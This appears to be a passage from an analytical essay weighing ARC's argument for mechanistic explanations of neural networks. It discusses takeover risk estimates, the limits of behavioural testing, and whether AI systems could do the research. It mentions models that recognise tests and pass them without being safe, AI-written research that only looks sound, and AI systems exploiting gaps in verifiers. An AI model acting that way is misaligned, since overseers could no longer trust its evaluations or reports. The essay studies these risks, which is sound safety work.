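The first premise, about behavioural evidence, is well supported. The Astra tests can't establish that failure rates are very low, and a model that recognises tests can pass them without being safe. The best objection is that developers may not need to exclude these failures, because good training, monitoring and restrictions on what a model can do might together reduce the risk enough.

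Christiano, ARC's head, largely accepts this. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of AI systems without the systems taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them too carelessly to prevent a takeover. Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since work on using existing methods well could prevent those failures.

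A commenter on Christiano's post thinks he gives existing methods too much credit. In the commenter's view, most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning with some attention to good behaviour, and it hasn't aligned even current models. If so, new methods are more valuable than Christiano's figures imply, though ARC's may not be the right ones.

The weakest premise is that the standard can be reached in time. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. By his estimate, the premise is probably false, so the argument works only as a bet on an unlikely success. He thinks the bet is worth making. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller benefits along the way, would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

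The reduction of 0.4 percentage points is a guess by Christiano, who runs ARC and is recruiting for it. He also has some influence over what OpenAI accepts as evidence of safety, since the OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees the company's safety practices. A reduction of that size would be remarkable for a small organisation, but he doesn't give comparable figures for other projects, so his estimate can't establish that ARC should come before them.

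He does offer a practical reason to try. ARC is now betting on a specific hypothesis that evidence can refute, and he thinks that if the hypothesis is wrong, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That makes the attempt a much smaller commitment than a decade of open-ended work.

His forecast is for mechanistic estimates. The chance that anyone will prove a useful bound on a frontier model's behaviour in the same period must be lower, because proving one means overcoming the growth of error bounds as well as the difficulty of finding explanations.

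Gao argues that rigorous work on small models may reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, so an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about producing an interpretable GPT-2. The main objection comes from Nanda and colleagues, who worry that such work may capture quirks of small models. Small networks may also solve problems in ways that large ones don't, in which case the lessons wouldn't transfer.

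A commenter on the DeepMind post defends work without an obvious application by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expect that too many already do, because they enjoy it. The comparison with Newton also fits Gao's position better than ARC's, because ARC says what it wants its methods to do, and people can judge its work by whether the methods succeed. So far, ARC's best results are for networks with random weights.

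The premises make a clearer case for having some people do this work than for giving it priority. Even Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment research should go into scientifically understanding how AI systems behave, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

### Leaving the work to AI researchers

Short timelines weaken the argument if people have to do all the research. They weaken it less if AI systems can soon do most of the research, because those systems could then do far more in a few years than ARC could ever do by hand. But that raises the question of why anyone should start now, when their efforts may be a tiny fraction of the total.

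Christiano replies that the period in which AI could help will be short and chaotic. If existing methods break down, he expects the world to gain months or years by slowing development, but probably less than four years. People will be busy with immediate threats. AI systems may work fast but produce conceptual research that only looks good, and people will have trouble recognizing this in a field they barely understand. He therefore wants the basic ideas in place beforehand. ARC is also trying to automate its own research as quickly as possible and is hiring someone to lead the effort.

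A clear standard would help people tell good research from bad. For example, a comment on Christiano's post describes an unreleased tool that supposedly calculates the exact accuracy of ARC's 432-weight network from its weights, which would solve ARC's challenge. The comment's summary of the tool, written by an AI model, is fluent, technical and full of precise numbers. It reports that the tool's figure, 0.953019, agrees with random sampling to all six decimal places. Independent calculations would normally agree that closely only if the sample contained tens of billions of inputs, so the tool may have been sorting the errors in a sample instead of deducing how many there would be.

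ARC's test on noisy copies of the network could settle this, while few readers could do so by studying the summary. The test's result wouldn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds, and a compact proof has the same advantage.

If AI systems produce thousands of such claims, tests like these will be more useful than any single explanation people could work out by hand today. This is the best reason to do some of the work now, and it holds even if people never explain a frontier model themselves. It applies most to the parts of the research that define success. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and researchers still translate explanations into verifiers informally. An AI system rewarded for passing a test could exploit either gap, so people need to close both before handing over the search for explanations.
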